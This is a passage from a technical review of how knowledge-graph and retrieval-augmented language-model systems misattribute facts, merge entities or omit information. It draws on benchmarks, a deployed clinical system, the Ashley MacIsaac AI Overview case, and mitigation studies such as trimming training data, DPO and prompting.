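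That improvement shows that merging helped on balance, but not how many merges were wrong. Comparing neighbours is risky when different things have similar connections. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "Large Language Models" and "Pretrained Language Models", which their software might group as possible matches because both run on GPUs. The terms overlap, but many pretrained models are small, so merging the two would attach facts about one group to the other. Two colleagues at the same lab, or two drugs for the same disease, could look alike for the same reason. The paper also tests a safer option, which keeps both entries and adds a "synonym" link between them, so the facts stay attached to their original entries.

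Nishida and colleagues' software linked each mention to an entry in a reference database. By the paper's measure, it chose the wrong entry for 9% to 15% of mentions, depending on the method and the collection, which gives a rough idea of how often the matching goes wrong. A wrong link doesn't always merge two entities, because the wrong entry may have no other facts attached to it.

### Surname collisions in company filings

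Amin (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, studied mistaken identity in a collection of 167,050 filings by 10,511 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The study compared three systems, all using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

- The text-to-SQL system had the model write a database query in the language SQL, then answer from the rows that the query returned.
- The vector system retrieved the eight passages closest in meaning to the question.
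- The GraphRAG system had the model write a query that identified the relevant companies in a graph. A fixed program then collected their details and looked up the text of their filings.

The three systems each answered 20 questions three times, for 180 attempts in all. GraphRAG passed 50 of its 60 attempts, text-to-SQL 36 and the vector system 9. A program marked the answers by looking for required and forbidden company names, topic words and correct citations.

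The program labelled six answers as falsehoods, all from the text-to-SQL system and all about people who held posts at more than one company. When asked about Monica Lozano, the system listed companies including Mondelez and Ternium, which belong to the records of Mariano and Santiago Lozano. The database query caused the mistake because it searched by name and returned the companies of everyone who matched. The model then wrote its answer from those rows, as instructed. It could not have detected the mix-up if the rows contained only company names, but if they included people's full names, it missed clear evidence of the error.

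Amin credits GraphRAG's clean record to the SEC's identification numbers, which differ even when names are the same, but the comparison with text-to-SQL doesn't establish that the numbers were the reason. GraphRAG did better on these questions, passing 14 of 15 attempts while text-to-SQL passed none. However, the SQL table contained the identification numbers too. A question gives only a name, so the graph system also has to find the person by name before it can use the number. The notes on the SQL database included an instruction to match on a single surname, and the notes on the graph included a similar example.

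GraphRAG's record also depends on what counts as a falsehood. It gave eight wrong answers on questions that required counting across the whole collection. In one, it correctly named Delaware as the most common place of incorporation for subsidiaries but gave their number as 2,415 instead of 62,504. The smaller number belonged to a single company, so the error was also a misattribution. The scoring program recorded it as an ordinary failure because the answer named no forbidden company and the program didn't check citations on counting questions.

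The rate of surname errors doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because Amin deliberately chose people whose surnames occur more than once in the data, apart from one control. Amin also wrote the questions and built the graph. The paper gives conflicting figures in places. For example, one passage reports that GraphRAG needed a second try at its query on 19 of 60 attempts, and another gives 34.

An earlier stage of the work suggests that a more capable system can make more of these errors. At first, the text-to-SQL system often declined to answer the questions about people. After Amin added a sentence to the database notes explaining how the data stored company names, the system gave more answers, and more false ones.

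Amin also describes how retrieval can turn an omission into a false statement. Database queries usually limit the number of rows they return. If a question covers three companies and the first has hundreds of subsidiaries, its rows alone can reach the limit. The model then receives no subsidiaries for the other two and writes that they have none. The fixed program in the GraphRAG system prevents this by fetching each company's details separately.

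Companies may leave minor subsidiaries off the lists they file, so even complete retrieval can't show that a subsidiary doesn't exist.

### Long answers from intact and corrupted graphs

Most of the answers in these two studies were names or short reports. In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2025) tested paragraph-length answers with a benchmark called OKGQA. Its 850 main questions, such as why Nixon resigned in 1974, ask for descriptions, explanations, predictions, comparisons and evaluations. For each question, the researchers took the DBpedia facts within two links of the entities it mentions and cut them from about 8,200 to 152. The system then retrieved separate triples, chains of triples or one connected subgraph from this smaller graph.

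A language model split each answer into individual claims and checked them, once against Wikipedia and once with Google searches. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's claims that passed.

| Material in the prompt | Wikipedia check | Google check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 82.5 |
| Triples | 72.5 | 89.2 |
| Chains of triples | 75.6 | 90.2 |
| Connected subgraph | 75.3 | 90.8 |

The graph helped all five models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 45.1% to 62.4% on the Wikipedia check when it received triples. But DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, so a model can easily pass that check by repeating them. This may be why the gains were much smaller on the Google check. Scores for the same answers also differed widely between the two checks, by 27 points when GPT-4o had no graph.

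The researchers then corrupted a growing share of the graph in four ways. They swapped the relations of two triples, replaced a relation with a similar but wrong one, replaced a triple's object with another entity, or deleted triples. Replacing an object puts a misattribution into the graph. Once about half the triples were corrupt, answers from separate triples or chains were less accurate than those GPT-4o could give by reasoning without a graph. When relations were replaced, the graph still helped with up to about 40% of the triples corrupted. Answers from connected subgraphs were less affected.

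Sui and colleagues conclude that a graph can reduce hallucination even when part of it is wrong. That doesn't mean that the models recognised the corrupt triples. Suppose a model takes a share $g$ of its claims from the graph and copies them faithfully, and the rest of its claims are as accurate as they would be without a graph, at a rate $a$. If a share $p$ of the triples is false, the accuracy of the answer is

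$$S(p)=g(1-p)+(1-g)a.$$

This is higher than $a$ whenever $p<1-a$, whatever the value of $g$. For GPT-4o, $a$ is about 0.55 on the Wikipedia check, so the graph should help until about 45% of it is false. That is close to what the researchers found, although the calculation assumes that the model treats every triple it is given as true. The calculation doesn't apply to deleted triples, which leave gaps instead of false facts.

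Both checks measure factuality rather than faithfulness, so a false triple that the model copied exactly counts the same as a falsehood it invented. OKGQA therefore measures how accurate the whole system is, but it can't show whether an error came from the graph or from the model.

### Finding the stage that caused an error

To separate them, an investigator needs a record of each stage's output. The table lists the comparisons to make for a false claim, working back from the finished text.

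| Compare | If they disagree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text with the retrieved facts | The model distorted them while writing | Two people with the same employer become collaborators |
| The retrieved facts with the graph and the question | The search chose the wrong entity or cut off facts it needed | A search for Monica Lozano returns Mariano's companies |
| The graph with its source | The error arose in extraction or merging | Two people called Ana Ruiz share a record |
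| The source with the world | The source was wrong | A Wikidata user enters a false date of death for Stan Lee |

The claim arose at the earliest stage where it appears without support from the stage before. For the merged Ruiz record, the text matches the retrieved triples and the triples match the graph, but the documents describe two people. An omission is easier to trace by starting from the source and following the fact forward until it disappears.

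The comparison is useful even when the answer is right. A model that receives a false date from the graph and writes the correct one from memory is unfaithful to the graph and hides its error. The same model may later replace a correct date with a false one.

When several stages look faulty, an investigator can correct the output of only one and run the system again. Nishida and colleagues did this for extraction by replacing the model's triples with the annotators'. The method works only if the system keeps the exact text it retrieved, the records as they were before merging, and a link from each triple to its source. Amin's graph keeps this link by labelling every connection with the number of the filing it came from.

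For systems that write reports in advance, experiments also need to compare each report with the triples in its community. This would also test Nishida and colleagues' explanation for the templates' success. In a sample of GPT-4o-mini's reports, annotators could mark each triple as present or missing and flag every statement that the triples don't support. Running the templates again without their definitions would then show how much of the gain came from information that may never have reached the model.

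## Wrong-subject answers in realistic and deployed systems

The evidence closest to everyday use comes from systems that retrieve passages of text rather than triples. These systems can mislead a user who asks about one drug by accurately reporting a real clinical trial of a different drug. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) measured how often this happens in a controlled benchmark and in a deployed clinical system.

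### One drug's evidence presented as another's

Suppose a doctor asks whether drug X helps patients with a certain disease. The system finds a report on drug Y, which treats the same disease, and the model answers, "In a trial of 300 patients, 41% went into remission," citing the report. The numbers are right and the report is real, but the doctor will assume that the trial tested X. Caruzzo and colleagues call this deceptive grounding, and it counts as misattribution by the definitions used here.

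Their benchmark has a factorial design, so it varies several features of the test in combination. A simple hypothetical version might vary whether the documents contain any evidence about X and whether Y is a similar drug, giving four conditions. This design can show whether one feature matters more when another is present. Under the conditions most likely to mislead, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% across 13 models. These stress-test results don't predict how often a user would meet the error, but they do show that the choice of model can make about a tenfold difference.

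Models fine-tuned on medical or biomedical text had rates of up to 86.7%, and Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found a similar gap on other medical tasks. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for seven general models and 51.3% for four specialised ones. But the general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is probably much larger than any of the specialised models. Isolating the effect of medical training would require comparing each medical model with the general model it started from.

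Caruzzo and colleagues also removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents. Misattribution disappeared, which is unsurprising, since a model can hardly present one drug's trial as another's if it never sees that trial. But the models kept failing. They sometimes made up results instead of reporting that they had found none, and all the remaining failures were of this kind. Caruzzo and colleagues infer that misattribution and invention have the same trigger. If so, filtering out documents about other drugs would change the type of error without necessarily producing a right answer.

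Some claims that look invented may also be facts about another subject, misattributed from the model's parametric memory. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examined 70 answers in which models had treated fictitious drugs as real. Two annotators traced all the claims in 22 answers to real drugs, some of the claims in another 33, and none in the other 15. Often the model had mistaken the made-up name for another name for a real drug and attributed that drug's properties to it. Comparing such an answer with the retrieved documents would show that the claims weren't in them, but not that they came from a real drug.

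The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found that search agents sometimes present the answer to a closely related question as the answer to the one they were asked.

Caruzzo and colleagues tested the deployed clinical system on 740 drug-disease pairs and found deceptive grounding in 7.8% of cases. If the system answered once for each pair, that is about 58 answers, consistent with a true rate of roughly 6% to 10%. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs have fewer published studies, so a search is more likely to return evidence about older drugs for the same disease. The model has also had less opportunity to learn about new drugs in training, and these figures can't separate the two explanations. They also don't give the rate per user question, because doctors may ask about some drugs far more often than others.

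### Why ordinary checks pass these answers

Automatic faithfulness checks such as *RAGChecker* (2024) usually test an answer one claim at a time. The remission sentence contains two claims, that a trial had 300 patients and that 41% of them went into remission. The report on drug Y entails both. Because the sentence doesn't name a drug, neither claim does, so the check never compares X with Y.

If the model had written "Drug X put 41% of patients into remission", the sentence should fail a strict check against the report. It might still pass if the checker gave little weight to names, or if the retrieved passage referred to Y only as "the study drug". A citation check has the same weakness when it tests only whether the cited document exists and contains the numbers. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that medical answers can mislead patients even when their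 content is literally accurate and comes from the source documents.

Let $D$ be the retrieved documents and $c$ a claim in the answer. An ordinary check requires

$$D \models c,$$

meaning that the documents entail the claim. Now let $r(c)$ be the entity that a reader would take the claim to be about, and $e(c)$ the entity that the supporting passage is about. To catch deceptive grounding, a check must also require

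$$r(c) = e(c).$$

Finding $r(c)$ may require the user's question as well as the answer, because the remission sentence does not mention X. Requiring every cited passage to be about X would be too strict, since a good answer may explain that nobody has tested X for this disease but that a related drug, Y, has worked.

Caruzzo and colleagues built a check of whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question, and report that no existing evaluation framework has such a check. Chiang and Lee's rule that one person's page must support a whole biography comes close. Applied to a question about drug X, it would catch an answer that combined trials of X and drug Y. But an answer taken entirely from Y's trial could pass, because it has a single consistent source, unless the method also confirmed that the source was about X.

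The new check found 98.7% of the faulty answers (its recall), and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were faulty (its precision). The researchers measured both rates against human labels, weighted to correct for how they had drawn the sample.

Precision depends on how common the fault is. If half the answers in the test collection were faulty, a precision of 97.0% would mean that the check wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound ones. In the deployed system, sound answers outnumber faulty ones by about 12 to 1, so the same check would have a precision of about 73%. It would still be useful for deciding which answers a person should review, but blocking every flagged answer would lose some good ones.

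### What carries over to triples

None of these rates transfers directly to a knowledge graph, because a triple always includes its subject and a passage may not. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search missed the passage with the answer, which said only "the country" because the name was in an earlier passage. If a system retrieved such a passage, the model would have to guess which country it described.

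Triples also make checking easier. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026), a pilot on heart disease, treats a claim as unsupported if its combination of subject, relation and object isn't in the retrieved part of the graph, so "drug X treats the disease" fails if the graph has only (drug Y, treats, disease). The checker still has to identify the subject from the text, and the remission sentence would be just as hard to resolve.

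A graph can also store a result separately from the drug. If each trial has its own entry, the facts about drug Y might be (Trial 12, drug tested, drug Y) and (Trial 12, remission rate, 41%). A search that returned only the second triple would give the model a result without naming the drug, much like the passage about "the country".

The conditions that encourage this error also exist in knowledge graphs. A common disease may have links to dozens of drugs, so a search that starts from the disease will return facts about many of them. If the question is about a new drug, few or none of those facts will be about it. When a subject is little known, a model may therefore misattribute facts to it as well as add facts from memory.

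Weak binding between facts and subjects could cause confusion when the prompt contains evidence about both drugs. It is a less natural explanation when the evidence is only about Y, because the model then has no fact about X to mix up with Y's. Researchers could test this by repeating the ablation with triples about both drugs, only Y, or neither, asking the same question about X each time, and counting misattributions, inventions and refusals to answer.

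### Errors in a system built like those in industry

Caruzzo and colleagues looked for one kind of error, whereas Leung and colleagues collected wrong answers of every kind from a system they had designed to resemble the ones companies use. The system split documents into chunks of 128 tokens, retrieved the eight closest to the question, and had a second model rank them and keep five. Llama 3 8B then wrote the answer. The researchers prompted it to use the supplied text, cite its sources, and say "I don't know" rather than make something up.

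Most of the analysis concerns DragonBall, a set of questions about finance, law and medicine. GPT-4o checked the system's answers to the 3,108 English questions against reference answers and marked 832 as wrong. The researchers examined 406 of these by hand, with access to the documents and the output of each stage, and confirmed 377 as errors. For each confirmed error, they recorded the earliest stage that went wrong and one or more types of error within that stage.

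They traced 161 errors to retrieval, 93 to generation, 77 to the splitting of documents and 46 to reranking. About a quarter of the errors came from the model that wrote the answers. The model may have made mistakes in other answers, because an answer with both failed retrieval and faulty writing counts as a retrieval error.

The taxonomy has 16 types of error, eight of them at the generation stage. The table gives the counts for those eight on DragonBall's English and Chinese questions and on CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia documents. A classifier based on GPT-4o-mini assigned the error types.

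| Generation error | DragonBall, English | DragonBall, Chinese | CLAPnq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of retrieved text | 178 | 213 | 607 |
| Fabricated content | 34 | 93 | 87 |
| Incomplete answer | 17 | 3 | 51 |
| Numerical error | 16 | 11 | 17 |
| Correct facts that don't address the question | 14 | 30 | 112 |
| Answering instead of abstaining | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| Reliance on parametric memory | 4 | 0 | 46 |
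| Wrong order or timing of events | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All generation errors | 272 | 370 | 933 |
| All answers marked wrong | 832 | 1,284 | 1,222 |

Misinterpretation was by far the largest type in all three sets, but the classifier is unreliable. It matched the researchers' choice of error type only 40.3% of the time and their choice of stage 57.8% of the time. It also assigned too many of the 377 confirmed errors to generation, 122 compared with the researchers' 93. Misinterpretation is a broad category that covers any misuse or misrepresentation of the retrieved text. Misattribution and fusion would both fall under it, and the counts don't show how many of the 178 were either.

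The paper's example of misinterpretation resembles both. A user asks what sentences two defendants received from two different courts. The system answers that M. Ward got four years in prison and that the other defendant has 30 days to appeal "this judgment". The other defendant had received five years in a separate case.

According to Leung and colleagues, the model treated the facts about the two defendants as related and wrongly combined them. The word "this" ties the second defendant to Ward's judgment, which is a fusion error, and leaving out the five-year sentence is an omission. If the right to appeal was really Ward's, the answer also misattributes it, but a reader can't tell because the published example doesn't include the retrieved passages.

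Other examples in the collection look similar, but their errors began earlier, in retrieval or reranking. One answer gives M. Cooper's sentence and leaves out Y. Nelson's because the retrieved passages didn't contain it. In another case, the search found H. Price's eight-year sentence, but the reranker discarded the passage. The model's output noted that Price's sentence was missing but still said that G. Torres, who got four years, had the longer one.

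Splitting documents at sentence boundaries and giving the model more passages reduced wrong answers on the English DragonBall questions from 832 to 534. But errors that the classifier assigned to generation rose from 272 to 288, and misinterpretations fell only from 178 to 164. This suggests that better retrieval does little to stop a model from misusing the passages it receives.

Part of that result may come from how the study classified errors. It counted an error as a generation failure whenever more than half of the necessary passages reached the model, even if a vital one was missing. When retrieval improves, more of the remaining errors meet this condition, including some in which the model still lacked a fact it needed. Llama 3 8B is also a small, old model, and the study didn't test whether a stronger one would make fewer of these mistakes with the same passages.

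### A musician and another man's convictions

In December 2025, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because of an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google often shows above its search results. MacIsaac said the summary falsely claimed that he had convictions for sexual assault, internet luring and other offences, and that he was on the national sex offender registry (The Canadian Press, *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, 2025). The Sipekne'katik First Nation, which was hosting the concert, confronted him with the summary and cancelled it. The First Nation later apologised in a public statement and called the affair a case of mistaken identity (quoted in Godin, *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation*).

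The only information about the source material comes from MacIsaac, who has said that the claims were taken from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. If he is right, the case resembles the surname collisions in company filings, though with far worse consequences. But his account doesn't establish how the error happened. The search may have returned only articles about the other man, which the model then applied to MacIsaac. The model may have received articles about both men and combined them, or an earlier component may already have treated the two as one person. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the exact passages the model received.

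Google's public response didn't settle the question. According to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), a later Canadian Press report, Google Canada said in December that it changes its summaries often and uses cases of misinterpreted web content to improve the system. That is consistent with a mistake by the model, but it is a general statement that doesn't explain what went wrong in this case.

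MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. The lawsuit might have revealed the inputs, but Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that he ended it with a notice dated July 29. It is also unclear whether Google apologised. MacIsaac said in December that it had, but in his statement of claim he said that it had not.

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a pending American case brought by James Keene, a former FBI operative by his own account, whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview said he was serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article didn't say so. He also alleges that similar false statements continued to appear into September 2026. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.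 If they are, the summary made a false claim about Keene and cited the wrong source for it, but the complaint alone can't show whether the life sentence came from another person's record or was made up.

Such cases show that a wrong-subject answer can lose someone work and damage their reputation, and that people act on these summaries without checking them. They can't show how often the errors occur, because nobody outside the company knows how many summaries about people it produces or how many are wrong. Counting entries in incident collections doesn't help much. The AI Incident Database's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) and the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) are about the same man, so adding the two collections would count him twice. Both collections also depend largely on someone noticing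 an error and making it public. If the summary had credited MacIsaac with another fiddler's award, probably nobody would have reported it.

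## Attempts to prevent the errors and what they show about causes

If an explanation of these errors is right, removing the supposed cause should make them rarer. An attempt to prevent the errors can therefore also test the explanation, as long as it changes one thing at a time and its evaluation counts omissions and additions separately. Most of the attempts below meet only one of these conditions.

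### Training texts that go beyond their graphs

An early graph-to-text model received two facts about Neff Maiava, the dates of his birth and death, and wrote that he was an Albanian actor. Maiava was an American Samoan wrestler. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Hallucination Mitigation in Natural Language Generation from Large-Scale Open-Domain Knowledge Graphs* to argue that models learn to add facts because their training texts contain facts that are missing from the paired graphs.

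The argument follows from how fine-tuning works. Training adjusts the model to make each text $y$ more probable given its graph $G$, and the fit is best when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data:

$$p_\theta(y \mid G) = p_{\text{data}}(y \mid G).$$

Suppose that some training texts are paired with graphs that contain only a birth date and a death date, and that 80% of these texts also give a nationality and a profession. A model that fits this data perfectly will give a nationality and a profession for 80% of such people. It has to guess both, since the graph contains neither, and the cause is the training data rather than a failure to learn from it.

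Large training sets often have this fault because software assembles them. Shi and colleagues built one called GraphNarrative, which pairs about 8.7 million Wikipedia sentences with small graphs from the knowledge graph Freebase. Their software finds the entities in a sentence and looks up the links between them, so any fact missing from Freebase appears in the sentence but not in the graph. If Freebase has exactly one link between two entities, the software treats the sentence as expressing that link. The sentence may connect them in some other way, and this mismatch could teach a model to word one relation as another.

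To fix this, the researchers trimmed the sentences. For each triple, a parser finds the grammatical path between the subject and the object. The software keeps everything from the leftmost word on any of these paths to the rightmost and cuts the rest. One sentence describes the program FlyBack as open-source backup software for Linux, based on Git and modelled on Apple's Time Machine. Apple and Time Machine aren't in the graph, so the trimmed version stops at "Git". The method can't remove words from the middle, so the trimmed version still calls FlyBack "open-source", which isn't in the graph either.

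Shi and colleagues fine-tuned one version of T5-large on the original sentences and another on the trimmed ones. Three people then checked both versions' texts for 100 graphs, without knowing which version had produced each text. They checked 100 training sentences in the same way. The table gives the averages per text.

| | Training sentences, original | Training sentences, trimmed | Model's texts after original | Model's texts after trimmed |
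|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities not in the graph | 1.16 | 0.31 | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| Relations not in the graph | 1.34 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| Missing relations | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

Added facts fell by about as much in the model's texts as in its training sentences, which is good evidence that the model learned to add facts from those sentences. Given only that Arthur Morry died in Brisbane, the version trained on sentences with more additions wrote that he died there "aged 79", and the other version left out the age.

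By contrast, most omissions by the model trained on the original sentences can't have come from copying gaps in the data, because it left out six times as many relations as those sentences did. Trimming made omissions more common, but it removed about eight unsupported relations for each additional missing one. The texts also became slightly less grammatical, and one was just a noun phrase.

Trimming also shortens the training sentences, and a model that learns to write less has less room for both additions and facts. Separating the effect of shorter sentences from that of removing unsupported material would have required a third version, trained on equally short sentences that still contained unsupported material. The counts also don't distinguish false links between supplied entities from links to new ones, so it isn't clear how many fusion errors the trimming prevented.

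Developers who only prompt a model don't train it on mismatched pairs, so such pairs can't directly explain most additions by today's prompted models. Those models may have learned similar patterns from ordinary text, as ChatGPT presumably did with "survived by", and nobody can trim all of a large model's training text. Mismatched pairs matter again when a developer fine-tunes a model or puts worked examples in the prompt. For instance, the WebNLG text that says Massimo Drago "currently" manages Cesena would be a bad example to use.

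Clean training texts aren't enough either. Lango and Dušek had specialists check the output of BART fine-tuned on WebNLG, and 40% of the texts contained added facts that the input didn't support. Shi and colleagues say that models trained on WebNLG rarely add facts, but they didn't count such additions.

### Rewarding agreement with the graph

Fine-tuning on example texts rewards a model for reproducing their wording. Another approach trains the model to prefer the more faithful of two texts about the same graph. Song and Gardent (2025), in *MuCAL*, trained a small model to rank the texts because human ranking is expensive.

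MuCAL converts a graph and a text into vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. Its training raises the similarity of matching pairs relative to mismatched ones. For one language, the loss is

$$\ell = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(t_i, g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(t_i, g_j)/\tau)},$$

where $t_i$ is a text, $g_i$ its own graph, and the $g_j$ all the graphs in the same training batch. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest competitors. The full version combines the similarities for texts in six languages.

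Most mismatched graphs are unrelated to the text, so the model learns little from them about small mistakes. Song and Gardent tested this by giving MuCAL each text with its correct graph and up to five altered copies. Removing a triple from the graph turns the matching statement in the text into an addition, and adding a triple creates an omission. The other changes replaced an entity or a relation, or swapped a subject and an object.

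Without special training, MuCAL was worst at detecting swaps. Of the 1,000 English pairs it scored highest, 409 were correct, 313 had a swapped triple, 167 had a replaced relation, 70 had an addition and 41 had an omission. After the researchers added graphs with swapped entities or replaced relations to the training data, the share of texts matched to the right graph rose from 47% to 73.5% (guessing would give about 17%).

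To create the preference data, six language models wrote texts for 18,723 graphs. MuCAL scored these texts and the existing one for each graph, and the researchers kept the best and the worst. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the chosen text $t_C$ over the rejected text $t_R$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_C\mid G)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_C\mid G)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_R\mid G)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_R\mid G)}\right)\right].$$

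Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before DPO, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the chosen text relative to that of the rejected text, measured against the fixed copy. The constant $\beta$ limits how far the model drifts from the copy.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5 1.5B on 472 new Wikidata graphs about subjects such as airlines and chemicals. FactSpotter and Data-QuestEval are other automatic measures of agreement between graph and text, and Song and Gardent also tried them as sources of preferences. The last column gives the number of word edits needed to turn the texts into the references, per 100 reference words.

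| Training | BLEU | FactSpotter score | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 30.5 | 81.0 | 61 |
| DPO with MuCAL | 35.2 | 93.9 | 59 |
| DPO with FactSpotter | 24.5 | 96.9 | 308 |
| DPO with Data-QuestEval | 21.3 | 92.8 | 306 |

Training on MuCAL's preferences improved all three figures. Training on FactSpotter's preferences raised the FactSpotter score further, but the texts needed about three edits per reference word to match the references, so they must have been at least three times as long on average. A few very long texts could account for much of this, and the extra words could be repetition. Still, a model rewarded for agreement can learn to raise the score by writing more.

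Song and Gardent don't report omissions and additions separately, and nobody rated the texts for faithfulness, but their examples suggest that DPO reduced both. For the drug valsartan, the fine-tuned model invented a chemical structure code, left out another identifier, and called the drug "anti-hypertensive", though the graph lists it only as a medication. After DPO, the model gave the codes correctly and used "medication". But they selected these examples because the two models' scores differed most on them. In examples chosen from the other extreme, DPO produced clumsy sentences, such as one saying that a championship "took place in snooker".

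Much of DPO's benefit may have come from cruder differences between the best and worst texts, such as whole facts missing, rather than from teaching the model to get relations right. A second version of MuCAL, which read the graph and text together, picked the right graph only 24% of the time in the test with altered copies. DPO with its preferences still raised the FactSpotter score to 89.2, a gain well over half as large as the better version's.

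A single score doesn't show whether a model wrote too much or too little. Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025), in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, built a measure that estimates precision and recall separately. They created its 1.77 million training pairs by adding, removing or changing triples in existing graphs, so they knew the correct precision and recall for each pair, as Gardent explains in *Neural Embeddings for Text and Knowledge Graphs* (2026). Preferences based on both scores could penalise a model for adding content as well as for omitting it.

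XQDT, the metric introduced earlier, lists the omitted, extra and incorrect triples, and a system could return this list to the writing model for revision. A version with 1 billion parameters, trained on artificial errors, had an F1 of 94.5 for omissions, 92.3 for incorrect facts and 66.8 for additions. Prompting a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 51.8, 52.3 and 13.2. Even allowing for the strict scoring of additions described earlier, the writing model would get more reliable information about what it had left out than about what it had added. These scores measure how well XQDT finds errors, not how well the writing model would correct them.

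### Examples and self-checks in the prompt

Iarosh, Panchenko and Salnikov (2025), in *On Reducing Factual Hallucinations in Graph-to-Text Generation using Large Language Models*, tried to get similar gains without training. They compared a short prompt, which asked the model to turn the graph into text, with a much longer one that included worked examples. In the longer prompt, they told the model to describe every node, use only information from the graph, work through the triples one by one, and silently correct any mistakes.

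Four models were tested on the 2020 WebNLG test set, and their texts were scored with AlignScore, a model that estimates from 0 to 1 how well one passage supports another.

| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.896 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.883 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.951 |

Three models improved and Llama hardly changed. The experiment doesn't show which part of the prompt helped, because the researchers compared the intermediate versions on only one two-triple graph. The instruction to stay within the graph may not have been what helped, since a second warning to trust the data made no difference in the Czech and Slovak experiment. The examples could have improved faithfulness, or just taught the models a plainer style that gets higher AlignScore results. GPT-4o's BLEU score also rose, from 0.287 to 0.340, which fits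 with a change of style.

It is also unclear which errors the score covers. Iarosh and colleagues define a claim as passing if the context contains all its information and doesn't contradict it. If the graph is the context and the text is the claim, a text that leaves out half the facts could still score 1. Yet they attribute some low scores to missing facts, and they had no human ratings to check whether omissions lower the score.

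The comparison with P², an older fine-tuned system that won the 2020 WebNLG competition, is even harder to believe. Its average AlignScore was 0.151, which would mean that nearly all its texts were badly unfaithful. The published examples are mostly accurate, so the scoring may have gone wrong.

P² scored 24% lower on graphs in which two triples have the same subject and relation but different objects. For example, one album in the data has two record labels, Polydor Records and Universal Music Group. P² wrote that Universal had "signed" the album to Polydor, a fusion error that turns two parallel facts into a deal between the companies. GPT-4o wrote that the album was "associated with" both labels, which is vaguer but adds no such link. In another text, P² credited a film's composer with writing the film. It named the real writer only as the producer and never mentioned the music, combining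 misattribution with omission.

Two triples of this kind don't specify how their objects are related. Researchers could prompt the model to list such objects side by side, and could then count how often it still joins them. This would test one cause of fusion directly, unlike Iarosh and colleagues' long prompt.

### Dividing the work

P² divided the task between a network that ordered the triples and T5, which wrote the text. Several later systems kept this division but used a larger model for the writing. One of them, DCU-ADAPT-modPB, entered the 2024 GEM task on factual, counterfactual and fictional data. Flan-T5 ordered and grouped the triples, and then GPT-4 and Mistral wrote sentences from that plan. The team hoped that a fixed plan would make the writing models less likely to invent facts.

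Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text Task*, report how people rated the English texts on the task's seven-point scale.

| | Avoiding omissions | Avoiding additions |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 5.57 | 5.73 |
| LLM average | 5.41 | 5.52 |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | 5.33 | 5.62 |

The system scored halfway between the two averages on additions and below both on omissions. Huidrom and colleagues see this as a trade-off in which constraining a model reduces invention but also reduces coverage. But the system's scores differ from the LLM average by only about a tenth of a point in each direction, and they report no significance test. They also don't explain how the organisers calculated the two averages.

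Their own inspection suggests a simpler cause for some of the omissions. When they looked at the intermediate plans, they found that Flan-T5 had sometimes dropped triples before GPT-4 or Mistral wrote anything. The writing models could only follow an incomplete plan. If $G$ is the set of input triples and $P$ the set in the plan, a few lines of code could check that

$$P = G$$

and rerun the planner when the sets differ. This would prevent those omissions without giving the writing models any more freedom. Huidrom and colleagues didn't count how many of the omissions started in the plan, so some may still have come from the writing.

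Lango and Dušek removed the language model from the final step. Several copies of a language model, each with its own role, design a rule-based Python program, write it, invent test cases and fix failures. The finished program, about 168 lines long on average, then generates the text. If memory and learned phrasing cause additions when a model writes the text, this method should remove the cause, although the model that writes the program can still build a bad phrase into a rule.

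The human check described earlier supports this explanation, because the program that GPT-4.1 wrote added nothing and omitted no more than Llama 3.3 did when prompted. The check covered only 100 texts from each, so the true difference in additions could be small.

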